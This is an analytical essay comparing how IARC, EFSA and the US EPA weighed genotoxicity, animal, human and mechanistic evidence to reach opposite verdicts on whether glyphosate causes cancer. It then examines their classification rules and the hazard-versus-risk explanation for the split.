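*How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019) is the fullest comparison of the evidence used by the EPA and IARC. Charles Benbrook, a pesticide consultant, had been a paid expert witness since 2016 for plaintiffs who blamed glyphosate herbicides for their lymphoma. He states that the lawyers had no role in the paper. He took the tests from the main tables of IARC's monograph and the EPA's 2016 assessment, and counted a test as positive if it found a significant effect at any dose. The table shows the number of positive tests and the total number of tests for each type.

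| Type of test | Glyphosate, registrant | Glyphosate, published | Products, registrant | Products, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation in bacteria | 0 of 23 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 28 | 1 of 3 |
| Other gene mutation | 0 of 4 | 1 of 2 | – | 1 of 1 |
| Chromosome aberrations, cells | 0 of 4 | 3 of 5 | – | 1 of 2 |
| Micronuclei, cells | – | 4 of 6 | – | – |
| Chromosome aberrations, live organisms | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 | – | 6 of 8 |
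| Micronuclei, live organisms | 1 of 14 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 15 | 7 of 13 |
| DNA damage (comet and similar) | 0 of 2 | 23 of 27 | – | 33 of 38 |
| **All** | **1 of 52 (2%)** | **35 of 52 (67%)** | **0 of 43** | **49 of 65 (75%)** |

Five published tests of AMPA, the main substance that glyphosate breaks down into, were all positive.

Benbrook also found that the EPA had cited only 51 of the 118 tests in IARC's main tables. Just 27 of those counted fully towards the EPA's conclusion, because the other 24 were tests of products, which EPA staff listed in an appendix and gave little weight. These figures make the EPA's review look less thorough than it was, because more than half of the 118 tests were on fish, frogs, worms, plants, bacteria and other non-mammals. The EPA cited 40 of the 54 tests on mammals or human cells.

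Benbrook also reports that the EPA considered 109 registrant tests, seven of them positive, that IARC did not consider. That figure cannot be right, because his main table has only 95 registrant tests in total, one of them positive. The 109 probably include some published work.

### Why industry and published results differ

Companies may have chosen tests that were unlikely to find anything. Of their 95 tests, 51 were bacterial, although the EPA requires only one such test for an active ingredient. Benbrook doubts that the additional bacterial tests did much more than lengthen the list of negative results. He acknowledges that several companies each needed their own set of studies. The published bacterial tests of pure glyphosate were also negative.

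Leaving out the bacterial tests hardly narrows the gap between registrant and published results. For pure glyphosate, 1 of the 29 remaining registrant tests was positive, compared with 35 of the 48 published ones. Also excluding comet and similar tests narrows the gap more, because they supplied 23 of the published positives and registrants ran only two such tests. That leaves 1 positive among 27 registrant tests and 12 among 21 published ones.

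Even those 12 are not all comparable with the companies' work. Benbrook labels one row of his table "mammalian gene mutation", but the only positive result for pure glyphosate in either body's tables that fits this row comes from fruit flies. The two positive tests for chromosome aberrations in live organisms must be those on onions and fenugreek.

Comparing registrant studies with others is fairer when limited to one test, the micronucleus test in rodents. On the EPA's list, which covers only mice and rats, pure glyphosate was positive in 1 of 14 registrant studies and 2 of the 5 others. If the sponsor made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still arise about 15% of the time. For glyphosate products, Benbrook's table gives 0 of 15 registrant studies and 7 of 13 others, a split that would arise by chance about once in 700 times. The choice of tests therefore explains much of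 the gap for pure glyphosate. A large gap remains for products, which important differences in the products or doses tested might explain.

Sponsors can also influence how a laboratory interprets its results. According to Benbrook, researchers on company studies sometimes find an effect but classify the study as negative because the dose was excessive, the cells were dying or the route of exposure was irrelevant. The EPA's list has a likely example. In a 2006 registrant study, mice that received 600 milligrams per kilogram had nearly twice as many cells with micronuclei as the controls after 24 hours, a significant difference. The study counts as negative because the increase was within the historical range and was absent at 48 hours. That judgement may be sound, since the dose was also harming the bone marrow, but academic researchers might well have reported the same data as positive. The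 EPA seems to have been inconsistent about this study. Its table shows 16 negative studies out of 19, while its summary gives 15, the number that would result from counting this one as positive.

Publication bias, the preference for striking results, would widen the gap by raising the share of positive results among published tests. Benbrook replies that about 27% of the published tests were negative. But many papers report several tests, so a negative result can be published alongside a positive one. He also lists 27 studies that appeared between February 2015 and December 2018, of which 26 were positive, and considers them further support for IARC. That share is suspiciously high, because even a chemical that damages DNA will produce some negative results, especially at low doses. He also counts a test as positive if any dose gives a positive result, which makes false positives more likely.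 If a laboratory tries four doses and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 19%.

Company and independent laboratories could separate these explanations by testing the same batches of glyphosate and products, provided they chose the tests and doses beforehand, read the slides without knowing the doses and published all the results. If the company laboratories also found broken DNA in the comet test, the choice of tests would be the main explanation. Publication bias would be the main explanation if the independent laboratories' positive results mostly disappeared. Rereading old company slides blind would show whether sponsors had influenced the interpretation. The EU's newer rule on notifying EFSA of studies does not cover unpublished university research.

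### Injected and swallowed doses

IARC's evidence of genetic damage from pure glyphosate in live mammals was fairly thin. Its table has 11 results, five of them positive, and all five come from two papers on mice injected in the abdomen. One of these, Bolognesi et al. (1997), used only three or four mice per dose.

The regulators objected that the injected doses, 200 to 300 milligrams per kilogram, were near or above the level that kills half the mice, which EPA staff put at 130. Dying cells break up their own DNA, so severe poisoning can produce a positive result for a chemical that does not damage DNA itself. The staff also calculated that, because the gut absorbs only about 30% of glyphosate, an animal would have to swallow roughly 700 to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram to get as much into its blood. That is at least 100 times their highest exposure estimate for an unprotected worker.

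The argument about lethal doses is weaker than it seems. The EPA's table lists no significant signs of toxicity for one of the two positive papers, Mañas and colleagues (2009). Companies injected mice with much higher doses, up to 3,024 milligrams per kilogram twice in two days, and recorded one death. Their estimates of the lethal dose were as high as 4,032 milligrams per kilogram, so the lethal dose evidently depends on the preparation. A better objection to the positive papers is that the companies' mice had no extra micronuclei. Seven of the nine injection studies on the EPA's list were negative, some of them at much higher doses than the positive ones.

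Feeding studies mostly support the regulators. Nine of the ten oral micronucleus studies were negative, and the tenth found an increase only in female mice that received 5,000 milligrams per kilogram twice. In one of the negative studies, the US National Toxicology Program, a federal programme with no commercial interest in glyphosate, fed mice up to 3,393 milligrams per kilogram a day for 13 weeks. IARC's working group cited the programme's 13-week feeding experiments for other effects, but the group's table of genetic results does not include the micronucleus finding.

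The table also omits a study that would have helped IARC's case. In 2013, Mañas and colleagues gave mice glyphosate in drinking water for two weeks and found more DNA breaks in the blood and liver at both 40 and 400 milligrams per kilogram a day. IARC has explained that its sections on mechanisms cite representative studies rather than every study. That is reasonable for a literature this large, but readers cannot tell why a particular study is missing.

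EPA staff listed the drinking-water study but concluded that the only positive findings in live animals came from "relatively high doses" irrelevant to people. Tarazona and colleagues describe all the oral studies as negative, although their own table includes a weak positive. A dose of 40 milligrams per kilogram is about six times the EPA's top estimate for a worker and about a hundredth of what some mice received in the cancer studies. The drinking-water result deserved a more specific answer, such as that strand breaks may be temporary.

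Newer studies report effects at still lower doses. In one on Benbrook's list, Milić and colleagues gave rats between 0.1 and 10 milligrams per kilogram a day and found DNA breaks at every dose. The EU's acceptable daily intake, 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, is within that range. The results would be important if other laboratories could repeat them, but studies of this kind have often disagreed. Santovito and colleagues reported chromosome damage in human white blood cells at 0.0125 micrograms per millilitre, while Mañas and colleagues had seen none at a concentration some 80,000 times higher.

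Both sides cite a 2016 analysis in which Ghisi and colleagues pooled the micronucleus studies. Benbrook cites it because micronuclei increased overall with both glyphosate and the products containing it. The regulators point out that among mammals, the increase was confined to animals that were injected, with no significant difference in those that swallowed the chemical.

### Pure glyphosate and the products

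Ghisi and colleagues also found a much stronger response to products than to glyphosate alone. Other direct comparisons often give the same result. Peluso and colleagues injected mice with a herbicide containing 30% glyphosate and found altered DNA in the liver and kidneys, but glyphosate alone did not have this effect. Woźniak and colleagues saw DNA damage in human white blood cells from a Roundup product at 5 micromoles per litre, but from pure glyphosate only at 250. Ingredients also vary between brands. One herbicide broke the DNA of earthworms, while another did not, even at 16 times the dose.

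If glyphosate products are more toxic than glyphosate alone, surfactants are the most likely reason. They help glyphosate enter cells, and some are harmful themselves. Tarazona and colleagues report that polyethoxylated tallowamines, a common type, are several orders of magnitude more toxic to cells than glyphosate and can damage DNA. The team also accepts that one of the added ingredients and some of the products may be genotoxic. However, the EU review focused on glyphosate itself and left the assessment of products to the member states. EPA staff described the greater toxicity of products as a hypothesis.

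The National Toxicology Program, working with the EPA, began testing glyphosate and the products containing it side by side. In preliminary results that Rice and colleagues presented in 2018, the products killed more than 90% of human liver and skin cells at concentrations 20 to 50 times lower than glyphosate did. Pure glyphosate had no effect below about 1.7 grams per litre. Benbrook counts this work among his 26 positive studies, as evidence of oxidative stress. The tests he describes measured cell survival, reactive forms of oxygen and the cells' energy supply, so they do not establish that glyphosate or the products damage DNA.

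*Glyphosate Harmless Tool or Sneaky Poison* (Guyton, 2017), a set of slides by an IARC scientist, rates the evidence of DNA damage as strong for glyphosate products and, separately, for pure glyphosate. The rating is easier to defend for products, because the positive results for pure glyphosate come mainly from comet tests and cells in dishes, while the tests in bacteria and live mammals are mostly negative. But those negative results do little to reassure farmers, who spray the products. FERN's *Untangling the cancer risks of glyphosate* reports that the editors of the journal that published Benbrook's paper thought the evidence on pure glyphosate was relevant to residues in food and the evidence on products to people exposed at work.

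### People living near aerial spraying

All the genetic studies of exposed people concern glyphosate products. Two of the three papers are by the same researchers in Ecuador, where aircraft had sprayed one of these products near the northern border. In 2007, Paz-y-Miño and colleagues compared 24 people, two weeks to two months after spraying, with 21 unexposed people and found significantly more DNA breaks in the exposed group. In 2011, they reported normal chromosomes in 92 people from ten communities, two years after the last spraying. The cells may have repaired the earlier damage, or the damage may have had a cause other than the spraying. We can't tell which from these two studies because they used different tests on different people.

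The Colombian study is more informative. Bolognesi and colleagues (2009) took blood from residents of three sprayed regions before spraying, five days after it and four months after it. Aircraft sprayed two of the regions to destroy coca and poppies, and the third to ripen sugar cane. Micronuclei in white blood cells increased significantly in all three regions. Because the researchers compared the same people before and after spraying, lasting differences in diet, smoking or past pesticide use could not explain the increase. IARC singled out this study in the rationale for its classification.

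IARC's own working group also recorded several reasons for doubt. The size of the increase did not match the amounts sprayed in each region. Four months later, the count had fallen significantly in only one region, although the effect of a brief exposure should fade. IARC contradicts itself about people who said the spray had touched them, reporting higher counts among them and then no association. The monograph describes repeated samples only from the sprayed regions. Without unsprayed people tested on the same schedule, the study could not rule out that a change in season, illness or the use of other pesticides had contributed to the increase.

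In the sugar-cane region, pilots added no extra surfactant to the herbicide, yet micronuclei still increased. This is some evidence that added surfactant isn't the only cause, though the herbicide itself may have contained a surfactant. A better study would follow sprayed and unsprayed villages at the same time and measure glyphosate in each person's urine.

### Oxidative stress

Cells constantly produce reactive forms of oxygen and neutralise them with antioxidants. Oxidative stress occurs when cells produce more than they can neutralise, and the surplus can damage DNA. IARC's working group reviewed many experiments in which glyphosate or its products caused oxidative stress in rodents, fish and human cells, but it had no such data from exposed people.

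The working group was particularly impressed that antioxidants could block the effect, since this suggests that reactive oxygen was the cause. In one experiment, a herbicide raised oxidant levels in human skin cells by about 90%, and an antioxidant prevented the rise. But all the antioxidant experiments the monograph describes used a commercial product or a mixture of pesticides, so they do not support the statement in IARC's rationale that antioxidants blocked the effects of glyphosate itself. The group also warned that the dye used in some of the skin-cell studies is an unreliable marker.

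Pure glyphosate raised markers of oxidative stress in the blood, liver, kidneys, skin and brain of rodents. Results in human cells were less consistent. In liver cancer cells, a glyphosate-based product caused oxidative stress but glyphosate alone did not. In white blood cells, glyphosate increased oxidative DNA damage only at 580 micrograms per millilitre, roughly 76,000 times the average concentration in the urine of Colombians living near sprayed coca fields. The 2013 drinking-water study found DNA breaks in mice but only minor signs of oxidative stress, so EPA staff suggested that the breaks had another cause.

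Germany's BfR accepted that researchers had observed oxidative stress, but held that this alone was not enough to infer that glyphosate damages DNA or causes cancer in people. BfR was right, because many ordinary processes cause oxidative stress without leading to cancer. But IARC did not rely on oxidative stress alone. Such a common finding can slightly strengthen the case that glyphosate causes a tumour when other evidence already links the two, and it would add more if experiments found the effect at the doses farmers receive.

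## How each body combined the evidence into a verdict

Each body graded the human, animal and mechanistic studies, and had written rules for combining those grades into a single category. The rules are similar enough that one body's can be applied to another's grades, which shows that the split came from the grades rather than the rules.

### The combination rules

IARC's working groups grade the human and the animal evidence on the same four levels: sufficient, limited, inadequate, and "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity". Under the *Preamble* in force in 2015, limited human evidence and sufficient animal evidence normally lead to Group 2A. Kathryn Guyton, a toxicologist at IARC, gave this reason for the glyphosate verdict in Scientific American's *Widely Used Herbicide Linked to Cancer*. Limited human evidence with less than sufficient animal evidence leads to Group 2B, as does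 inadequate human evidence with sufficient animal evidence. If the human evidence is inadequate and the animal evidence is inadequate or limited, the agent usually goes into Group 3.

Mechanistic evidence can then move the agent up or down. For example, an agent with sufficient animal evidence but inadequate human evidence can move from 2B to 2A if there is strong evidence that the mechanism causing cancer in animals also operates in people. IARC also lets a working group choose a higher or lower category than the criteria strictly give, because no criteria can cover every case.

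EU law copies IARC's definitions of sufficient and limited evidence. According to REACHOnline's *Classification criteria for substances*, which reproduces the legal text, human studies that establish a causal link put a substance in Category 1A. Sufficient evidence in animals supports Category 1B, even without human evidence. Limited evidence in either people or animals supports Category 2, and limited evidence in both can justify 1B case by case. Reviewers must also consider other factors. The law lists eleven, including whether tumours appeared in one sex or both, whether the doses were so toxic that they distorted the result, and how the tumours arose. These factors can raise or lower concern, but lowering it generally requires more complete information than raising it.

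The EPA's 2005 guidelines have five descriptors and illustrate each with examples rather than a fixed formula. "Carcinogenic to humans" usually requires strong human evidence. "Likely" can apply to a chemical that caused tumours in more than one species, sex or strain, with or without human evidence. "Suggestive" can apply to a small increase in tumours in a single study, and "inadequate information" can apply to sparse or contradictory data. "Not likely" requires data robust enough to leave no basis for concern, such as sound studies that found no carcinogenic effect in either sex of two species, provided no other human or animal data suggest that the chemical causes cancer.

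### The grades side by side

| Evidence | IARC | EU | EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Limited, for NHL | "Very limited", not enough to classify | No conclusion possible for NHL; no sign of a link with other cancers |
| Animal | Sufficient | Unlikely to cause cancer in animals | No tumours attributed to glyphosate |
| Mechanistic | Strong for genotoxicity and for oxidative stress | Unlikely to be genotoxic | No convincing evidence of mutations in animals that swallow it |
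| **Category** | **Group 2A** | **No classification** | **Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans** |

The bodies disagree in every row, but most sharply about the animal evidence. IARC rated the human evidence limited and the EU rated it about one level lower, but their ratings of the animal evidence are at opposite ends of the scale.

### Swapping the grades

If the EU's reviewers had accepted IARC's grades, EU rules would have pointed to Category 1B, because sufficient evidence in animals is enough for that category. The IARC participants who criticised the German assessment in 2016 argued that glyphosate could also reach 1B by the case-by-case route, which needs only limited evidence in both people and animals. A reviewer could therefore have lowered IARC's animal grade from "sufficient" to "limited" and still had legal grounds for 1B.

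Applying IARC's 2006 rules to the EU reviewers' findings takes some translation, because the reviewers did not use IARC's labels. The closest labels are "inadequate" for the human evidence and "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity" for the animal evidence. Under IARC's rules, that combination leads to Group 3, or to Group 4 if a broad range of mechanistic data strongly supports a lack of carcinogenicity.

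The table shows the likely result of each set of grades under each set of rules, with the actual verdicts in bold. The last row shows a set of grades that none of the bodies chose. The EPA column is the least certain because the EPA's guidelines leave the most to judgement.

| Grades | IARC's 2006 rules | EU rules | EPA guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC's | **Group 2A** | Category 1B | Likely |
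| The EU's | Group 3 or 4 | **No classification** | Not likely |
| The EPA's | Group 3 or 4 | No classification | **Not likely** |
| Limited in people and animals, mechanism not strong | Group 2B | Category 2, possibly 1B | Suggestive |

The verdict depends much more on the grades given to the evidence than on the rules for combining them. The grades in the last row arguably describe the evidence best. Under the definition that IARC and the EU share, animal evidence is limited when the data suggest an effect but questions remain about how to interpret the studies, which is a fair description of the mouse tumours. If all three bodies had settled on those grades, they would have reached similar verdicts. IARC would have called glyphosate a possible carcinogen, EFSA a suspected one, and the EPA a chemical with suggestive evidence of carcinogenic potential.

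If most of the EU's experts had called the human evidence "limited" instead of "very limited", the EU's rules would have supported Category 2, whatever the experts concluded from the animal studies. They could still have used the additional factors to argue against classifying glyphosate, but they would have had to explain why.

IARC's grade of "sufficient" for the animal evidence was also borderline. That grade normally requires malignant tumours, or a suitable combination of malignant and benign ones, in two species or in two independent studies of one species. The rat tumours that the working group counted were all benign, and benign tumours alone support only a grade of "limited". The grade therefore depended on both mouse studies, one of which found kidney tumours and the other haemangiosarcomas. The definition doesn't require the two studies to find the same type of tumour. If the working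 group had attributed either result to chance, the grade would normally have been "limited".

Rules and grades overlap somewhat, because each body also has guidance on how to grade. EU reviewers look for a plausible explanation when tumours increase in only one sex, and they set aside tumours that excessive toxicity could have caused. Tarazona and colleagues found no equivalent instructions in IARC's *Preamble*. The EU also discounted some of the mouse tumours partly because their incidence fell within the historical range, but the *Preamble* discourages reviewers from dismissing a significant increase for that reason alone.

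The written guidance contributed to the disagreement but did not determine the EU's verdict. Excessive toxicity is one of eleven factors, and two of the mouse studies had tumor increases at doses that the EU's reviewers did not consider toxic.

### How many grades IARC could have lowered

IARC could have reached the same verdict on glyphosate even if it had graded the animal evidence as limited, because it judged the mechanistic evidence strong. At the same meeting, the working group put the insecticide diazinon in Group 2A because it judged the mechanistic evidence strong, although the evidence in both people and animals was limited.

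IARC (2019) made this pattern explicit when it revised the *Preamble*. Group 2A now generally requires at least two of these three findings:

- limited evidence in people
- sufficient evidence in animals
- strong evidence that the agent has key characteristics of carcinogens

At least one of the findings must involve exposed people, human cells or human tissues. An agent with only one of the three generally goes into Group 2B, and an agent with none usually goes into Group 3.

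In 2015, IARC found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence. Under the new rules, glyphosate would stay in Group 2A if a working group withdrew any one of these findings, but if the human evidence became inadequate, the mechanistic evidence would have to be strong in human cells. Withdrawing two findings would move it to Group 2B.

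Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019), a team of IARC staff and the outside experts who advised on the revision, explain the other changes in *The IARC Monographs*. Working groups used to consider mechanisms mostly after combining the human and animal grades, but they now weigh all three together. IARC also abolished Group 4 and moved its contents into Group 3. Earlier classifications remain in force until a new working group reviews the agent.

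Two of the changes could affect a future review of glyphosate, in opposite directions. Sufficient animal evidence and strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people can now routinely lead to Group 1, which the old rules allowed only in exceptional cases. The few genetic studies of people living near aerial spraying are probably too weak to count as strong mechanistic evidence. The new *Preamble* also advises caution about oxidative stress unless the agent has other key characteristics of carcinogens. The mechanistic case would therefore depend mainly on genotoxicity, the part that regulators dispute most.

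### One judgement counted several times

According to Tarazona and colleagues, IARC's working group found the lymphoma link more credible because of its animal and mechanistic findings, while the EU's experts found the same link biologically implausible because their findings were negative. A mistake about one kind of evidence could therefore affect how a body judged the others, so a verdict that would stand without one of its three kinds of evidence may be less secure than it seems.

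Some of this is good practice, because an excess of lymphoma among farmers who spray a chemical is less likely to be a coincidence if the chemical also causes lymphoma in mice. Epidemiologists have long asked whether an association makes biological sense, and EPA staff combined the evidence under headings that included plausibility and coherence.

Reviewers risk counting the same evidence twice when they combine studies. Suppose the human studies alone double the odds that glyphosate causes cancer. One reviewer thinks the animal studies double the odds again, and another thinks they halve them. If each counts the animal studies once, the first reviewer ends with four times the original odds and the second with the odds unchanged.

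If each reviewer begins by adjusting the human evidence to fit the animal evidence, the first now thinks the human studies quadruple the odds, and the second thinks they leave the odds unchanged. Both then count the animal studies again in the final step. The first ends with eight times the original odds and the second with half, a 16-fold difference, although they disagree only about the animal studies. Neither IARC nor the EU calculates odds like this, but the same double counting can happen when reviewers combine evidence in words.

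In the EU assessment, the negative view of the animal studies removed the main reason for classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen and made the association with cancer in humans seem less plausible. It also led reviewers to conclude that they did not need to work out how the tumours might have arisen, which made part of their reasoning circular. One of their objections to the tumours was that they increased in only one sex and no sex-related mechanism explained why, but a study of mechanisms might have explained the difference.

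The account of IARC is less certain because Tarazona and colleagues took no part in its meeting and relied on the monograph and the *Preamble*. IARC's procedure also provides some protection against double counting. The subgroups on human and animal cancer each propose their own grade, as *Summary of IARC Monographs on Formaldehyde, 2-Butoxyethanol, and 1-tert-Butoxy-2-Propanol* describes for an earlier meeting. IARC summarized its case on the human evidence without mentioning animals. It cited associations in the case-control studies that persisted after adjustment for other pesticides, and said that the Agricultural Health Study neither supported nor contradicted them. However, the whole working group settles the grades at the end, when everyone knows what the other subgroups have proposed.

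A body's grades for the three kinds of evidence can also agree even if it grades each kind without consulting the others. IARC's working group tended to treat a positive result as a signal even when other studies did not find it, whether the result came from a case-control study, a mouse study or a comet test. The regulators tended to want the result repeated before they believed it. Either approach is defensible, but a body that applies the same one to all three kinds of evidence will probably get three grades that favor the same conclusion, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

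### Fifty-three pesticides

Tarazona and colleagues' comparison of 53 pesticides gives no sign that IARC is generally more inclined than the EU to call chemicals carcinogenic. The EU was stricter for 14 pesticides, IARC was stricter for 11, and their classifications were equivalent for 29. These counts add up to 54, so at least one of the published numbers is wrong, but an error of one would not change this conclusion. If neither body were generally stricter, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 11 would occur by chance about 69% of the time.

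Eight of IARC's 11 stricter classifications come from its recent monographs. Without them, IARC was stricter in three cases and the EU in 14. IARC may therefore have become stricter relative to the EU, possibly because its recent working groups have made more use of mechanistic evidence. Some of the eight could differ because the two bodies assessed the substances at different times, but that is a poor explanation for glyphosate, which both assessed in 2015.

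The comparison also has limits as a test of bias. IARC had assessed only 58 of the more than 1,300 active substances in the EU's pesticide database, and it chose them partly because they were suspected of causing cancer. The comparison also counts disagreements without measuring their size, and on glyphosate the two bodies were two steps apart.

### Criticisms of IARC's method

The longest recent attack on IARC's rules is *IARC's Precautionary Science* (2026) by Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer who has spent more than 40 years defending companies in court. He argues that the agency has built the precautionary principle into its classifications, meaning the idea that society should act against a possible harm before the science is certain. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise and limited government, published the paper. Schachtman's clients benefit when courts give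 IARC less weight, but readers can check his arguments about the rules against the rules themselves.

Schachtman objects that "probably" in Group 2A does not mean probably. A working group could think there was only a 10% chance that a chemical causes cancer in people and still put it in 2A. Jurors and journalists assume a chance above 50%, and one expert witness for plaintiffs in the glyphosate litigation told a court that the label meant 70–90% certainty. IARC is open about giving the word no numerical meaning, but it is still a poor choice. The EPA's guidelines have the same problem, since they also specify that "likely" does not correspond to a measurable probability. None of the three bodies attaches numbers to its categories, so nobody can check how often the chemicals they call "probable" or "unlikely" carcinogens turn out to cause cancer.

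Schachtman also calls the definition of limited human evidence incoherent, arguing that a causal explanation is not credible while chance, bias or confounding might still explain the association. This goes too far, because a doctor can credibly suspect that a lump is cancer before a biopsy has ruled out a cyst. Without a grade for suspicion, reviewers would have to treat a worrying but unproven association the same as no data. The criticism would apply equally to EU law. Schachtman argues more persuasively that the boundary between limited and inadequate evidence is vague. The definitions do not specify how credible a causal explanation must be, and IARC and the EU's experts placed the same lymphoma studies on different sides of that boundary.

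Another complaint is that IARC demands more evidence to clear an agent than to condemn it. To find that human evidence suggests no cancer, IARC requires several consistent studies that cover the full range of exposures and have narrow confidence intervals. In decades of reviews, it put only one chemical, caprolactam, in Group 4, and then abolished the group. Schachtman adds that IARC has been unable to clear even water, air or vitamins. But the agency selects agents that are already under some suspicion. Samet and colleagues argue that ruling out a hazard for every population, exposure and type of cancer is nearly impossible in practice.

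Some asymmetry is unavoidable because one well-established effect proves that a chemical can cause cancer, but negative studies can't prove that it never does, however many there are. EU law also requires fuller information to lower concern than to raise it. Even so, abolishing Group 4 made IARC's scale less informative. A working group can now add a sentence describing an agent as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity, but the agent still shares a category with chemicals that hardly anyone has tested.

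Schachtman counts about 500 agents in IARC's Group 3, nearly half the total, so IARC's record does not suggest that it condemns almost everything it reviews. *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* counts 135 agents in Group 1, 98 in Group 2A and 329 in Group 2B.

The 2006 *Preamble* already allowed IARC to place an agent in Group 1 without sufficient human evidence in exceptional cases, so Schachtman is wrong to say that the 2019 version introduced this. Both versions also require the working group to name the organ or tissue affected when it finds sufficient human evidence, contrary to Schachtman's claim that it can do so without specifying a type of cancer.

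Schachtman argues that an IARC working group can rely on the studies that show an association and disregard the rest, because it does not have to publish a protocol fixing its criteria beforehand. Samet and colleagues respond that the 2019 rules set out how to search for studies and judge their quality, and that members must explain their reasoning. Someone not involved in a study must also write or check its summary. Samet and colleagues decided against a compulsory checklist because different kinds of evidence need different questions. These safeguards make an evaluation easier to check afterwards, but they do less than a protocol would to stop reviewers from choosing their criteria once they know the results.

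The criticism most relevant to glyphosate is statistical. Schachtman notes that IARC's definition of sufficient animal evidence includes no significance level and no method of allowing for the many tumour types each study examines. With hundreds of tests across the glyphosate studies, two significant results for different tumours could easily arise by chance, and two such results in mice were enough for IARC's highest animal grade. EU law copied the definition and so has the same gap. EU reviewers addressed it by checking whether similar studies found the same tumours, a sensible test that IARC could add to its definition.

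## How far hazard against risk explains the split

A week after EFSA published its verdict in November 2015, Reuters asked several specialists how glyphosate could be both a "probable" and an "unlikely" cause of cancer. They said, in a story that the Lincoln Daily News carried, that both bodies were probably right in their own contexts, because IARC identifies hazards and EFSA assesses risks. Many people have since repeated this explanation, which is appealing because it doesn't require either body to have made a mistake.

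The reasoning is sound in principle. IARC asks whether glyphosate can cause cancer under any conditions. A regulator has to decide whether farmers may spray it and shoppers may eat traces of it, so it asks whether glyphosate causes cancer at the doses those people receive. If a chemical gave mice tumours only at thousands of milligrams per kilogram, IARC could call it a hazard and a regulator could call the risk negligible without contradicting each other.

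The distinction between hazard and risk explains the split only if the regulators accepted that glyphosate might be a hazard, or at least left the question open, and then dismissed the risk because people's doses are low. The specialists also gave other reasons. Peter Jenkinson, who ran part of a chemicals consultancy, said that IARC lets one positive study outweigh a larger number of negative ones. That claim is about how to weigh evidence, which would matter just as much if both bodies were judging hazard. David Coggon, a professor of occupational medicine, said that the right level of precaution under uncertainty depends on value judgements. Two bodies could ask the same question and require different amounts of proof, but EU law had copied IARC's definitions of sufficient and limited evidence.

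### EFSA's verdict was about hazard

The difference between hazard and risk doesn't explain EFSA's verdict, because EFSA also assessed hazard. The EFSA announcement that prompted the Reuters story says that glyphosate is unlikely to pose a carcinogenic "hazard", and the full EFSA conclusion uses the same word. Portier and 95 other scientists criticized the verdict in an open letter that month, and EFSA's *Specific responses to the open letter sent by Prof. Christopher Portier* again describes the assessment as one of carcinogenic hazard. It also quotes official guidance that there is "a strong link" between IARC's criteria and the EU's.

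The EU assesses a pesticide in two stages. Reviewers first establish what harm the substance can do, which settles its classification, then estimate people's exposure and compare it with safety limits. Tarazona and colleagues write that a hazard is intrinsic to the substance, so all evaluations should agree on it. The cancer verdict belongs to the first stage, and EFSA's reasons for discounting the tumours, such as inconsistency between studies, do not depend on how much glyphosate people eat or spray.

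EFSA also assessed risk, but it based its limits on harm other than cancer. Its reviewers started from 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, the highest dose that did no harm to pregnant rabbits or their young. They divided this by 100, the usual allowance for differences between species and between individuals, to get an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. The limit for workers applies to the absorbed dose, and the gut absorbs only about 20% of glyphosate, so they multiplied 0.5 by 0.2 to get a limit of 0.1. They also set the EU's first single-day intake limit for glyphosate and found that people who apply it need protective equipment. EFSA therefore rejected the cancer hazard but tightened the controls on other risks, which is almost the reverse of the popular account.

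Dose matters in the first stage in one way, because EU reviewers may discount tumours that appear only at toxic doses, as they did in two of the mouse studies. This is a judgement about hazard rather than risk, because it concerns whether the chemical caused the tumours directly, not whether people receive such doses.

### The EPA's two-part verdict

EPA's *Glyphosate Issue Paper* (2016) is harder to classify as an assessment of hazard or of risk. It concluded that the evidence best supported the descriptor "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" at "doses relevant to human health risk assessment". The EPA's advisory panel pointed out that the descriptor is about hazard and the reference to doses is about risk. The panel treated the whole conclusion as a hazard statement because the paper was not a full risk assessment.

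EPA staff supported the conclusion with two arguments. The first relied on their guidelines, which allow the descriptor "not likely" if there is convincing evidence that a chemical does not cause cancer below a certain dose. The staff put that dose at 500 milligrams per kilogram per day, far above the 7 they estimated for the most exposed workers. If they had made only this argument, the common explanation would fit the EPA well, since the agency could have accepted that glyphosate causes tumours in mice and still reassured the public.

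But the staff also concluded that glyphosate had not caused the tumours at any dose in any of the 15 animal studies. They were therefore denying a hazard, which makes the argument about relevant doses unnecessary.

In Agri-Pulse's *EPA data review finds no cancer link for glyphosate* (2016), Jennifer Sass of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked how the EPA could make a finding about relevant doses when the government had only just begun testing food for glyphosate. Her objection is weaker than it sounds, because the EPA's high estimate for young children assumes that every relevant food contains the maximum legal residue. As long as growers obey the law, that estimate is an upper limit even without measurements.

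The reference to dose soon disappeared. When the EPA announced its draft risk assessment in December 2017, it called glyphosate "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" without qualification. A 2019 EPA press release quoted the US Department of Agriculture as saying that other regulators had found no "carcinogenic hazard".

In April 2018, EPA staff answered members of the public who had cited IARC's classification. They said their review was more robust because it used 15 acceptable animal studies to IARC's eight (by their count), left out genetic tests on worms and fish, and was more transparent. They did not say that IARC had judged hazard while EPA had judged risk, although that would have been the easiest way to answer the critics without faulting IARC.

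### The joint FAO/WHO meeting

The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), which advises on residues in food, fits the explanation best. In May 2016 it judged glyphosate in food unlikely to give people cancer, although it had ruled out carcinogenicity only in rats and could not exclude tumours in mice at very high doses. According to Tarazona and colleagues, the panel took that possibility into account in its risk assessment. It therefore judged the risk from food to be low without ruling out a hazard, which is what the common explanation supposes all the regulators did.

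The press largely missed the distinction between hazard and risk. Neslen (2016) reported in the Guardian's *Glyphosate Unlikely To Pose Risk To Humans, UN/WHO Study Says* that the UN/WHO finding "flatly contradicts" IARC's. EcoWatch's *UN Says Glyphosate ‘Unlikely’ to Cause Cancer* more carefully reported that the two findings appeared to conflict and that the WHO had acknowledged the difference. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, insisted that there was no contradiction. The distinction has therefore been useful to glyphosate's opponents as well as its defenders.

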